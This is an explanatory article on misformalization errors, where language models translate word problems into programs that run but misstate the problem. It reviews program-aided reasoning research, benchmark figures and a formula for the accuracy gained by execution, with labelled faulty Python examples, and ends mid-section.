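# Misformalization errors when language models translate problems into executable programs

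## What a misformalization is and where it arises

A misformalization is a program, or a formal model such as a system of equations, that runs without error but does not represent the problem it was meant to solve. Misformalizations can arise when a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, solves a problem by writing code and leaving the calculation to other software. That software calculates reliably, but the code may specify the wrong calculation, and you often can't tell from the output whether it does.

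The language model first turns a problem in words into a program or formal model, which is the translation step. In the execution step, an interpreter (software that executes code) or a solver (software that finds values satisfying stated constraints, or the best such values) then runs the result without the language model. The main alternative is chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step in ordinary language and does the calculations itself as well as setting them up.

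### Handing the calculation to a machine

Two groups proposed this division for word problems at almost the same time, late in 2022. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL* (short for "program-aided language models"), showed a model a handful of sample questions, each followed by a short Python program and no final answer. The model then wrote a program of the same kind for a new question, a Python interpreter ran it, and the result was the answer. One of the sample questions concerns Olivia, who has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. How much does she have left? A program for that needs only a few lines:

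```python
money = 23
spent = 5 * 3
left = money - spent
print(left)        # 8
```

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, justified the division by arguing that language models do badly at arithmetic on large numbers, complex equations, and anything that repeats many times. They calculated that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time would get a run of fifty right less than 1% of the time. A Python loop does all fifty in a few lines. Their method can also work from an instruction alone, without sample programs, but the model then sometimes goes back to reasoning in comments, which the interpreter skips, so they had to lower the probability of the character that opens a comment.

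Both groups reported higher accuracy than with prose chains. Gao and colleagues wrote that the answer is "guaranteed to be accurate, given the correctly predicted programmatic steps". This guarantee covers the execution step and assumes a correct translation, which the language model still has to produce on its own.

In *Logic-LM* (2023), a model writes the facts and goal of a logic problem in a symbolic language, a solver derives the answer, and another component puts that answer back into words. As in arithmetic, the reasoning is sound only if the symbolic version is correct. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) separates planning from execution and allows that the language model may execute the plan itself. On that view, a chain of thought written in prose also depends on a translation of the problem, and using a program changes only what executes the plan.

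### The vial problem

A clinic is open every day from 3 March through 17 March. Each day it gives 12 injections of 1,500 microlitres each, drawn from 10 mL vials. Staff cannot combine leftovers from different vials. How many vials does the clinic need?

Twelve injections a day for 15 days is 180 injections. Each injection takes 1.5 mL, so a vial provides six injections and leaves 1 mL unusable. The answer is therefore 180 / 6 = 30 vials.

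```python
import math

days = 17 - 3 + 1                                # 15, both end dates count
injections = days * 12                           # 180
dose_ml = 1500 / 1000                            # 1.5 mL
doses_per_vial = math.floor(10 / dose_ml)        # 6
vials = math.ceil(injections / doses_per_vial)
print(vials)                                     # 30
```

Four faulty versions follow. Each replaces a single line of the program above and leaves the rest alone.

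```python
# 10 mL read as 10 doses
doses_per_vial = 10                              # prints 18

# a unit slip: the dose becomes 0.15 mL
dose_ml = 1500 / 10000                           # prints 3

# one end date lost
days = 17 - 3                                    # prints 28

# leftovers pooled
vials = math.ceil(injections * dose_ml / 10)     # prints 27
```

All four programs print a whole number that could be a count of vials. An order of 28 would leave the clinic with none for the last day, and an order of 27 would run out halfway through the day before. An order of 18 would last nine days, and an order of 3 would last a day and a half. A nurse would probably notice the order of 3, but only because nurses know roughly how long a vial lasts.

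Python stops with an error only when it meets an instruction it cannot carry out, such as a division by zero or a name that has no value, and none of the five programs contains one. The subtraction `17 - 3` is valid whether the numbers are dates or apples. Dividing by 10,000 is as valid as dividing by 1,000, because the unit appears only in the name `dose_ml`, and variable names, as Gao and colleagues observe, are meaningless to the interpreter (although the model writes better programs when the names are descriptive). The rule against combining leftovers appears only in the problem text. No line of the pooled program expresses it, so running the program cannot violate it. Finding any of these mistakes requires comparing the program with the problem text, which the interpreter never receives.

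Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, write *e* for everything observable when a program runs and φ(*e*) for the feedback that a repair system can draw from it. If the run fails, φ(*e*) is the error message. Otherwise, φ(*e*) = ∅, meaning there is no feedback. The correct vial program and its four faulty versions all yield ∅, so a system that retries only after an error will accept any of the five.

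### Four outcomes

Translating a problem into a program can have one of four outcomes. The program may crash. It may run and return a wrong answer with no sign of error, which is a silent failure. It may return the right answer because it represents the problem. Or it may return the right answer even though it represents a different problem.

Crashes are easier to detect and fix than wrong answers from programs that run, because a crash produces an error message that often shows where the problem is. Crashes also seem to be rarer. Vaccarino and colleagues had language models translate problems in three areas, with one attempt each and no repairs, and sorted the failures by whether the program had run.

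| Area | Translations | Wrong | Wrong, did not run | Wrong, but ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 5,020 | 1,088 | 131 | 957 (88.0%) |
| Constraint programming | 346 | 220 | 134 | 86 (39.1%) |
| Planning | 600 | 187 | 0 | 187 (100%) |
| All | 5,966 | 1,495 | 265 | 1,230 (82.3%) |

The overall figure mostly reflects logic problems, which supplied five-sixths of the translations. Most of the wrong constraint programs failed to run. Of the 187 planning failures, 116 come from problems whose text was defective. Excluding them lowers the overall figure only slightly, to about 81%.

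Newer models still fail silently, at rates that vary widely with the task. *MintEval* (2026) tests whether code for a trading strategy behaves as the instruction requires. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced 55 silent failures in 200 programs that compiled, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did far worse. Yet the same Claude model rarely mistranslates university mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had it and GPT-6 Astra each translate 227 textbook statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. An automatic judge rejected 54 of the translations, but a closer review attributed only 4 of those rejections to translation errors. One likely reason is that textbook theorems have standard wordings and a large library of ready definitions, while trading instructions have no standard wording.

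The right answer from a wrong program is harder to count, since a check of the answer passes it. The vial problem has such a case too:

```python
vials = days * math.ceil(12 * dose_ml / 10)      # prints 30
```

This version pools the leftovers within each day. Twelve injections take 18 mL, which rounds up to two vials a day, or 30 vials over fifteen days. The program breaks the rule about leftovers but still gives the correct answer, because 12 injections at six per vial happen to need exactly two vials. At 13 injections a day it still prints 30, but the 195 injections over fifteen days need at least 33 vials at six per vial.

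Researchers who train models to turn sentences into formal queries have long called such cases "spurious programs". Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, call them the main difficulty in training with weak supervision, because a program that reaches the correct answer for the wrong reason can pass for a good one. Spurious programs arise readily in optimization, where a solver looks for the best plan under given limits. *SemOPT* (2026) reports a problem that fixes total investment at 200,000 yuan. The system under test wrote "at most 200,000" instead, but the answer still matched because the best plan uses the whole budget.

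*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) found four such models in the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and explains that they can arise when a wrong constraint does not bind at the best solution for the data at hand. New data can then expose the error. *ORGEval* (2025) describes a car factory whose model contains one constraint too many. The model gives the correct result with the original figures. When the production capacity is raised to 200, the correct model's solution is 100 SUVs for $5,000 in revenue, but the faulty model still limits production to 40 vehicles.

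A benchmark that scores only final answers counts all of these as correct. This affects the counts in the table. For logic and constraint programming, Vaccarino and colleagues scored the answer and not the program, so the 4,471 translations they count as correct include an unknown number that are not faithful to their problems.

### Where the mistake enters

Chen and colleagues manually examined 198 numerical questions that their method got wrong on TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and text. They distinguished value-grounding errors, where the program assigns the wrong number to a variable, from logic errors, where the numbers are right but the calculation is wrong. Of the failures, 47% had only value-grounding errors, 33% had only logic errors, and 15% had both. They judged the program's answer to be correct in the remaining 5%. Of the faulty vial programs, the one that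 pools leftovers has a logic error, and the other three have value-grounding errors.

Formal mathematics already uses the word "misformalization". *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, defines it as a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one. The paper attributes 252 of the 291 cases its contributors have fixed to the translation, 23 to omissions in the source, and 16 to errors in the source.

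A faithful translation can be marked wrong when the source text contains errors. The defective planning problems that Vaccarino and colleagues found are in Planetarium, a benchmark that generates its questions from templates. In one family of problems, about a robot painting floor tiles, one template printed the robot's name where its position should have been, and another reversed the relation between neighbouring tiles. Both faults affected 3,086 of the 6,172 problems in that family. The models copied the garbled positions and built the mirrored grid that the sentences described. Their programs matched the text they had received but scored zero on every affected problem in the sample.

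### Two meanings of "faithful"

Much of the literature on these programs uses the word "faithful" in two senses that are easy to confuse. A program is faithful to the problem when it represents what the problem states. Zhang and colleagues, for example, call a Lean statement faithful if it expresses the same mathematical claim as the sentence it translates. A program or a text is faithful to the reasoning when it shows how the model reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses this second sense and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people.

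A program can be faithful to the model's reasoning without being faithful to the problem, and vice versa. Suppose a model takes "10 mL" to mean ten doses, writes `doses_per_vial = 10` and reports 18. Its program accurately records its misreading of the problem. Now suppose a model works out 30 in prose, or remembers the answer from its training data, and then writes the correct program. That program is faithful to the problem but reveals little about how the model got 30.

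*Logic-LM* describes its reasoning as "faithful" because a solver produces the answer by running the program. The answer therefore depends on the program, but this doesn't explain why the model wrote that program rather than another.

The two properties also require different evidence. Anyone who can read Python can compare the vial program with the problem line by line and find the missing day. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning, because people without access to the model's workings can judge only how plausible the explanation is. The correct vial program would look equally convincing whether or not the model had reasoned that way.

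## Estimating how much accuracy execution can add

The vial problem takes about half a dozen easy calculations. A language model that sets it up correctly in prose will almost certainly reach 30, so running a program adds almost nothing to its accuracy. A program can help more with a problem that needs five hundred additions, because the model is more likely to get one of them wrong. If the program only takes over the calculating, the gain in accuracy can't exceed the share of problems that the model would have set up correctly and then miscalculated.

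### The ceiling

Let *t* be the share of problems that a model understands correctly when it reasons in prose, meaning that it picks the right quantities and the right operations. Let *c* be the share of those problems that it then calculates correctly. Leaving lucky answers aside,

prose accuracy ≈ *t* × *c*

An interpreter calculates correctly, so a program's accuracy depends on the translation alone. Let *t′* be the share of problems that the model translates correctly into code that runs. Then

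program accuracy ≈ *t′* + lucky hits

where a lucky hit is a right answer from a wrong program, such as the vial program that pools leftovers within each day. If writing code makes the model neither better nor worse at understanding problems, *t′* equals *t*, and the gain from execution is *t* − *tc*, or *t*(1 − *c*).

Suppose a model understands 80% of problems and calculates 90% of those correctly. Prose scores 72% and execution 80%. The other 20% are all translation errors, and no interpreter can remove them. Other values give very different gains:

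| *t* | *c* | Prose | Program, if *t′* = *t* | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 72% | 80% | 8 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 40% | 80% | 40 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 15% | 30% | 15 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 97% | 98% | 1 |

Execution adds much accuracy only when a model sets up many problems correctly but miscalculates many of them. The gain is therefore small for weak models, which set up few problems correctly, and for strong models on short problems, which they rarely miscalculate.

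Execution can also lower accuracy. In the 80% and 90% example, it does so when *t′* falls below 0.72, which happens if the model mistranslates just over a tenth of the problems it would have understood in prose. Crashes also lower *t′*, because a program that stops with an error gives no answer, while a prose chain nearly always gives one.

Models rarely reach the correct answer by chance when the answer can be any number. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, read 50 reasoning chains in which Google's LaMDA model had answered a school word problem correctly, and their appendix lists one that was correct by chance. In that problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many remain. The chain calculates that 12 swim and 12 enter the cave, then gives the correct answer,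 12, without subtracting either group from 36.

On yes/no questions, a wrong setup gives the right answer about half the time. If this happens with probability *g* for both prose and programs, an accuracy of *a* becomes *a* + (1 − *a*)*g*, and the gain is multiplied by 1 − *g*. With *g* = 0.5, the 72% and 80% become 86% and 90%, so the measured gain falls from 8 points to 4.

### Problems with many steps

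Most translations involve several steps, and one wrong step makes the whole translation wrong. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets a ten-step translation right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Calculation errors compound in the same way. Suppose a problem has *n* steps to translate and *n* to calculate, and the model gets each calculation right 99% of the time. Execution helps when the translation is right but the model would have made a calculation error, so the gain is 0.98ⁿ × (1 − 0.99ⁿ). This is about 8 points at *n* = 10 and peaks at about 15 points near *n* = 40. It falls back to about 8 points at *n* = 100, because only 13% of the translations are then correct.

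A loop is different because it may take two lines to write but run fifty times, so there are two chances for a translation error and fifty for a calculation error. Chen and colleagues' run of fifty additions is an example, and it is close to the best case for improving accuracy through execution.

The independence assumptions fail partly because the steps in one translation depend on the same reading of the problem. A model that takes "10 mL" to mean ten doses will make an error at every step that uses the vial size, while a model that has translated nine quantities correctly will probably translate the tenth correctly too. Errors are therefore concentrated in fewer problems, and the true share of error-free translations is higher than 0.98¹⁰.

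Misunderstanding and miscalculation also tend to occur on the same problems. Wei and colleagues read another 50 LaMDA chains, all with wrong answers. A calculation error was the only fault in 8% of them, and another 34% contained a calculation error along with some other mistake. A calculator could therefore fix only 8% of the failures, and counting every chain with a calculation error would overstate that as 42%. The formula holds only if *c* is limited to problems that the model understood.

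### The results of 2022 and 2023

The first large comparisons used Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI withdrew in March 2023. Their main test was GSM8K, a set of about 1,300 grade-school word problems. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Model | Problems | Prose | Program | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Codex | GSM8K | 65.6 | 72.0 | 6.4 |
| PAL | Codex | GSM-Hard | 23.1 | 61.2 | 38.1 |
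| Program of Thoughts | Codex | GSM8K | 63.1 | 71.6 | 8.5 |
| Program of Thoughts | Codex | FinQA | 40.4 | 64.5 | 24.1 |
| Program of Thoughts, 40 samples | Codex | GSM8K | 78.0 | 80.0 | 2.0 |
| Program of Thoughts, 40 samples | Codex | FinQA | 44.4 | 68.1 | 23.7 |
| Program of Thoughts | GPT-4 | GSM8K | 92.0 | 97.2 | 5.2 |
| Program of Thoughts | GPT-4 | FinQA | 58.2 | 74.0 | 15.8 |

GSM-Hard comes close to a direct test of the formula. Gao and colleagues made it by replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The wording stays the same, so *t* should hardly change while *c* falls. If *t′* = *t*, the PAL scores imply that Codex set up 72% of the original problems correctly and calculated 91% of those correctly. On GSM-Hard the figures are 61% and 38%. The gain from execution grew sixfold, almost entirely because the model made many more arithmetic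 errors. Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of prose chains and found the reasoning nearly identical in 16. Putting large numbers into the sample questions raised the prose chains' score only from 23.3 to 23.8.

GSM-Hard favours programs somewhat, because Gao and colleagues computed most of its answer key with PAL itself. When a PAL program had answered the original question correctly, they changed the number in it and reran it. For the remaining questions, they sampled more programs, then worked out the last 50 answers by hand. A program that was right by luck on the original numbers could put a wrong answer in the key, and PAL could then earn credit for repeating the mistake. They checked 25 of the programs and found no such case.

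Some of the altered questions also make no sense. One describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars, 9,318,738 of them red, and asks how many are yellow. Codex set up the subtraction correctly in prose but got −55,828,829 instead of −46,593,607. Neither is a possible number of cars. An interpreter handles seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits, so such questions may explain part of the 11-point fall in PAL's own score.

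The questions in FinQA are about company financial reports, where figures often run to millions. Chen and colleagues attribute the large gap there mainly to miscalculation, even though they accepted prose answers that were off by up to 0.1%. The GPT-4 result may be too high. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reports a rerun of the same method with GPT-4 that scored 69.4% instead of 74.0%. Compared with the original prose score, that would reduce the gain from about 16 points to 11.

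Sampling removes most of the advantage of programs on GSM8K, but not on FinQA. In the rows marked "40 samples", the model answered each question 40 times and the most common answer was used. This cut the advantage of programs on GSM8K from 8.5 points to 2.0. Gao and colleagues found much the same with PAL, which scored 80.4 against 78.0 for prose. This is probably because occasional arithmetic slips produce many different wrong answers, so the right one still gets the most votes. With figures in the millions, a model may miscalculate on almost every attempt, and then the right answer doesn't win the vote. Voting can therefore replace an interpreter when the arithmetic is easy, but it requires 40 answers per question instead of one.

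### Why a calculator added so little

Fixing arithmetic explains only part of the gain from execution. With Codex on GSM8K, prose reasoning scored 63.1. Adding a calculator raised the score by 2.3 points to 65.4, while using a program instead raised it by 8.5 points to 71.6.

This is partly because the calculator was crude. Wei and colleagues ran every equation in each finished chain through Python and carried the corrected results into later equations by matching strings of text. This method can correct "3 × 25 × 8 = 300", one of the errors they found, by replacing the 300 with 600. But it can't correct a calculation that the chain describes in words, and it can miss a number that appears later in another form. Chen and colleagues say the procedure was too rigid to catch many of the errors. On ASDiv, another set of word problems, the calculator even lowered the score of Google's largest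 model, PaLM, from 73.9 to 72.6.

A calculator also does less than an interpreter, because it can evaluate an expression but cannot solve an equation for an unknown. A program can do this by calling SymPy, a Python library for algebra. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, adding a calculator left Codex's accuracy at 45.3%, while programs scored 54.1%. When Chen and colleagues sorted the AQuA questions by type, programs gained most on equations, symbolic problems, counting problems and problems with repeated steps. The two methods did about equally well on plain arithmetic, probability and geometry. The boundary between *t* and *c* therefore depends on the tool, since rearranging an equation counts as reasoning when the model has only a calculator but as calculation when it has SymPy.

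The remaining possibility is that writing a program helps a model set the problem up, which would make *t′* larger than *t*. The style of the program affects accuracy. When Chen and colleagues replaced descriptive variable names with single letters, the GSM8K score fell from 71.6 to 60.2. When they asked for one equation instead of a series of steps, it fell to 45.8, far below prose. Gao and colleagues got a similar 47.8 from one-line programs. The same interpreter ran all of these programs, so the differences come from the translation step. A program with named quantities and small steps may well be a better way to set up a word problem than prose is. These experiments don't show how much of the remaining six points comes from better setup and how much from errors that the calculator missed.

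The audit of wrong LaMDA chains gives a separate estimate of how much perfect arithmetic could add. Arithmetic was the only error in 8% of the wrong chains. LaMDA got 85.7% of GSM8K wrong, so correcting those chains would add about 7 points to its score of 14.3%. The calculator added half as much, raising the score to 17.8%, but the two figures are compatible because the 8% comes from only four of 50 chains. Perfect arithmetic would not have corrected the other wrong chains. In 16%, the words were right but an equation contained the wrong number, and 22% lacked one step. The remaining 54% needed substantial rewriting, nearly always because the model had misunderstood the question.

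The calculator helped more on easier problems. On MAWPS, a collection of mostly short word problems, it raised the accuracy of UL2, a small Google model, from 19.1% to 42.7%, but raised Codex's only from 92.6% to 93.3%. UL2 evidently set up many problems correctly but miscalculated the answers, and Codex made few such errors.

### When translation costs more than it saves

Programs did worse than prose reasoning on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that take several facts to answer. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had Codex translate the questions into Datalog, a language for logical rules, and ran the resulting programs. The programs scored 63.0%, compared with 72.5% for prose reasoning and 63.9% for Codex with no reasoning. With 40 samples per question, the gap widened to 79.8% for prose reasoning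 and 65.2% for programs.

The formula explains the loss. Once a model knows when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, it has almost nothing left to calculate, so *c* is close to 1 and execution can add almost nothing to offset a fall from *t* to *t′*. Lyu and colleagues examined the questions that the model got right in prose but wrong with their method. Datalog syntax accounted for 29% of these errors, probably because Codex had seen little of the language in training. Writing Datalog also seemed to disrupt the reasoning around it, since 17% of the errors involved irrelevant sub-questions, 10% wrong facts, and 10% invalid steps from the facts to the answer.

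Even the 63.0% overstates how often the programs reason correctly. Lyu and colleagues asked people to inspect reasoning chains that had led to correct answers. The reviewers judged only two-thirds of the StrategyQA chains fully correct, compared with more than 90% for math problems. At that rate, about 42 of the 63 points come from sound reasoning. One chain correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success but stated that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

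With the same model, the same method raised accuracy substantially on tasks that required computation, from 59.9% to 81.6% on questions about dates and from 48.5% to 58.9% on working out family relationships from short stories.

A model can also be too poor at coding to benefit from execution. Gao and colleagues tested PAL on three successive OpenAI models trained mainly on ordinary text. On GSM8K, the oldest scored 26.5 with prose reasoning and 8.6 with programs. The next scored 46.9 and 65.8, and the newest 65.3 and 69.8. Programs lowered the oldest model's score by 18 points but raised the next model's by 19, once it could code. The gain then shrank to under 5 points as prose reasoning improved.

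### Separating the program from its execution

Using a program instead of a prose reasoning chain changes both what the model writes and who does the calculation, since a machine runs the code. Separating these effects requires having the model write a program and then execute it itself. When Gao and colleagues did this with Codex on GSM8K, the score fell from 72.0 to 23.2. When Lyu and colleagues removed the solver from their method, the score on the same problems fell by 50.8 points. But in both experiments the model had to state the answer immediately after the program, without working out intermediate values, so the comparison with prose was hardly fair.

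*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways for a model to reach an answer. In the first, the model reasons in prose and may not use code. In the "simulated" route, it writes a Python program, traces its execution in words, and gives the result. In the "executed" route, Python runs the same program. The test covered 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, graph search and hard optimization problems such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Six models attempted 1,113 problems three times each, for a total of 20,034 comparisons.

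| Route | Correct |
|---|---|
| Prose | 17.2% |
| Program, simulated by the model | 17.4% |
| Program, executed by Python | 48.8% |

Writing code without running it made no measurable difference to accuracy (a gap of 0.15 points, 95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61). Running the code added 31.5 points (29.2 to 33.7). All six models gained, from about 24 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the best prose score, to 37 for Codestral, a code-specialized model. The advantage also grew as Tong and colleagues made the numbers longer and the tables larger, because accuracy fell for both methods that relied on the model's own calculation.

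They break the gain down with a more exact version of the ceiling formula. Let *C* be the event that the program gives the right answer when Python runs it. Let *e* be the chance that the model's simulation goes wrong on such a program, and *r* the chance that the model answers correctly even though the program fails. Then

gain from execution = Pr(*C*) × *e* − Pr(not *C*) × *r*

The first product came to 33.1% of all cases and the second to 1.6%, which gives the 31.5 points. Since 48.8% of the programs gave the right answer, the model must have reached a wrong answer when simulating about two-thirds of those. When the program was wrong or crashed, the model still answered correctly only about 3% of the time. Even that figure may overstate its ability to correct for a faulty program, because it could have ignored the program and answered from the question.

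Tong and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why code should be no worse than prose as a form of reasoning. They treat each piece of reasoning as a core that determines the answer plus surface detail, such as variable names or phrasing. Prose has all the surface variation of code and some extra, which averages to zero and says nothing about the answer. For a linear predictor that puts weights *v* on the surface details, the expected squared error is

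*R* = *R*core + *v*ᵀΣ*v*

where Σ, the covariance matrix, measures how much those details vary. The core term is the same for both, and Σ is at least as large for prose, so code never has the larger error. This follows almost immediately from the assumption that prose adds only noise. On StrategyQA the prose chains carried facts and inferences that went missing on the way to Datalog, and there the assumption fails, as Tong and colleagues allow it may when code leaves out relevant information.

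Their experimental results are also less clear-cut than the theory. They had each model turn programs back into prose, then gave it that prose along with the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0% from the question alone, 52.0% with the converted prose and 56.5% with its original prose. They report no significant difference between the two kinds of prose across the models they tested, but with Haiku the converted prose scored 4.5 to 13 points lower in every variant they ran.

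### The half that execution did not fix

Just over half of the answers in the 40-task test were still wrong with perfect execution. Tong and colleagues found that about 70% of the failed runs returned a wrong answer without raising an error, 12% crashed while running, 9% had invalid syntax and 9% ran out of time.

Misformalization probably does not explain all of that half, though. Ten of the 40 tasks, with 106 of the 1,113 problems, have a score of zero for every model on every route. They include sorting tasks, and Python can sort a list with a single built-in command that all six models can surely use, so their failure on every such problem looks more like a mismatch between the expected answer format and the one they gave. Leaving those ten tasks out raises the score for executed programs from 49% to 54%. Four other tasks, on selecting items and matching text, scored only 7.5% with execution,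 and some of those failures may have the same cause.

The average over 40 tasks conceals how much the gain from execution varied by type of task. On simple arithmetic, prose scored 46% and executed programs 86%. On the hard optimization problems the scores were 18% and 70%, and on binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list to find an item, they were 22% and 33%. The optimization tasks suit programs particularly well because a model can state such a problem in a few lines and leave an enormous search to the machine, provided that it states the right problem.

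### Gains for current reasoning models

The six models were not the strongest available when the paper came out in June 2026. Tong and colleagues also tested two stronger models on a smaller set of 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% with prose, 41.4% with simulated programs and 54.0% with executed ones. The 11-point gain over prose is about a third of the main result. However, the executed score is based on only 324 answers, while the other two scores cover all 350. If the missing 26 count as failures, the executed score is 50.0% and the gain is about 7 points.

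Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7% with prose and 77.5% with execution, but these scores are harder to compare because the first covers 330 problems and the second only 138. If every missing answer were counted as wrong, prose would lead by 50% to 31%. The paper's conclusion that execution is still more accurate for the strongest models therefore depends mainly on GPT-5.4. Both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Zhang and colleagues tested on university mathematics.

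Studies of smaller models on competition mathematics still find sizeable gains. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba averaged 27.3% over five sets of problems without code and 40.2% with it. On MATH500, the easiest set, its score rose only from 75.0% to 78.8%. On the 2024 AIME, a much harder American competition, it rose from 8.1% to 25.8%. This pattern fits the formula if harder competition problems also involve more calculation, such as checking many cases, which a program can do in a loop.

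*CoRT* (2025) trained two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, which already reasoned at length in prose before answering, to use code while they reasoned. Accuracy across five sets of mathematics problems rose by 4 points for the 32-billion-parameter version and by 8 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The models also wrote about 30% and 50% less text, respectively, than versions that reasoned only in prose, so execution can save computation even where it adds little accuracy. The accuracy gains combine the effects of extra training and running code, so *t*(1 − *c*) accounts for only part of them.

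Current systems also violate the formula's assumption that translation happens once. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model writes some reasoning and code, receives the output, and writes the next piece with all the earlier reasoning, code and output in its context. The study found that stronger models more often check intermediate results, abandon failed attempts and work backwards from the goal. Training a Qwen model on examples of these habits improved its accuracy by 6.3%, and by 10.7% when reinforcement learning followed. The same training helped only two of the three models tested.

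In such a system, running the program can improve the translation as well as the arithmetic. Suppose the model notices a fraction *d* of its wrong translations from their output and correctly repairs a fraction *r* of those. If it never spoils a correct program, its accuracy becomes *t′* + (1 − *t′*)*dr*. With *t′* = 0.8 and both fractions at one half, that is 85%, five points above the one-pass ceiling. The gain depends on the output revealing the error, as an order of 3 vials would and an order of 28 would not.

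## Transcribing quantities, units and boundaries

The language model must copy the facts in the problem into variables before the program can calculate anything. Three of the four faulty vial programs go wrong at this step. Each has a single wrong number but is otherwise sound.

### How common these slips are

Two early hand audits produced different results. Chen and colleagues examined TAT-QA failures in 2022 and found that 62% contained at least one wrong value.

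In 2023, Lyu and colleagues sorted 100 answers marked wrong on the school word problems of GSM8K. In their method, the model splits a question into numbered sub-questions, writes them as comments, and answers each with a line or two of Python. In 49 cases, a sub-question was wrong. In 24, the sub-question was right but the code failed to answer it, for example because it used a variable that hadn't been defined yet. In 12, the model misinterpreted a subtlety in the wording. Seven outputs stopped midway, five were correct but the dataset's answer was wrong, and three lacked a necessary sub-question.

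The difference probably comes from the problems. A TAT-QA question comes with a table and several paragraphs from a company report, so the model has many numbers to choose from. A GSM8K question is a few sentences long and nearly every number in it matters, which leaves more room for error in the plan than in copying the numbers. The GSM8K shares are also only approximate, because Lyu and colleagues grouped errors by similarity and sampled across the groups to get variety.

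A more recent audit, in *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025), found fewer misread values. It examined 80 programs in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had got a financial problem wrong. Only 7 used a wrong number from the text or table. In another 20 the model had misunderstood the problem, 21 used a wrong formula, and 32 had what the paper calls numerical calculation errors. Python did the arithmetic, so these last errors presumably came from the instructions in the programs or from numbers the model had worked out beforehand. The paper lists unit conversions, percentage formats, significant digits and signs among the things to fix.

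The fall from 62% to 9% is partly due to the test, which puts more weight on formulas than on finding numbers. But models have also become better at reading tables. DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.75% on 288 questions derived from TAT-QA, with a corrected answer key, whereas Codex had scored 69.0% on the original set. Multiplying the audit's shares by DeepSeek-R1's error rates suggests that misread values made between 0.5% and 1.6% of its answers wrong, depending on difficulty, and "calculation" errors between 4% and 5.5%. These figures are rough because the first range comes from only seven programs.

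### Misread quantities

Many company reports print the latest year first. A model that expects time to run from left to right will then take the two years in the wrong order:

```python
row = [120, 100]                             # revenue: 2024, 2023
growth = row[1] / row[0] - 1                 # faulty: -16.7%

revenue = {2024: 120, 2023: 100}
growth = revenue[2024] / revenue[2023] - 1   # 20%
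```

The faulty line gives a believable growth rate with the wrong sign. Looking values up by label instead of by position makes the mistake visible, because the year then appears in the line that uses it. Models can make the same mistake when reading charts. *FinMTM* (2026), a benchmark that includes questions about financial charts, reports that most low-scoring calculations had coherent reasoning but started from the wrong operand, such as a point on another curve or a local peak instead of the overall one.

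Comparisons go wrong when a word suggests an operation. Suppose Marin has nine balls, six more than Ellen. "More" suggests addition, but finding Ellen's number takes a subtraction:

```python
ellen = marin + 6              # faulty: 15
ellen = marin - 6              # 3
assert marin == ellen + 6      # the sentence, in its own order
```

An `assert` line stops the program if its condition is false. Here the condition restates the sentence without rearranging it, so the faulty version fails, with 9 on one side and 21 on the other.

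Opposite directions cause similar trouble. Lyu and colleagues give the case of Martin, who loses 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gains 1.75 if he eats donuts. The question asks how far apart his weight would be after five weeks. The model stored both numbers as positive and subtracted:

```python
difference = 1.75 * 5 - 1.25 * 5             # faulty: 2.5

cheerios, donuts = -1.25, 1.75               # change per week
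difference = (donuts - cheerios) * 5         # 15
```

A variable called `pounds_lost` indicates the direction of the change only in its name, which Python can't use in a calculation. Storing the change as a signed number makes the direction part of the value.

A program must also apply each percentage to the right base. In one of Tang and colleagues' problems, a hedge fund starts the year with $120 million and earns 35%. It charges 2% of the year-end value, then 20% of any remaining profit above a 5% threshold.

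```python
fee = 120 * 0.02                 # faulty: 2% of the opening value
year_end_value = 120 * 1.35
fee = year_end_value * 0.02      # 2% of the closing value
```

The investor's net return is $32.88 million with the first fee and $32.21 million with the second, too close for anyone to notice an error from the size of the answer. Giving the fee's base its own name at least lets a reader compare it with the words "year-end".

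### Numbers that don't belong

Some problems contain numbers that don't affect the answer. For example, if Rina has 18 mangoes and gives away 10, and her brother has 7, the brother's 7 mangoes don't affect how many Rina has left.

```python
left = 18 + 7 - 10     # faulty: 15
left = 18 - 10         # 8; the brother's 7 is not needed
```

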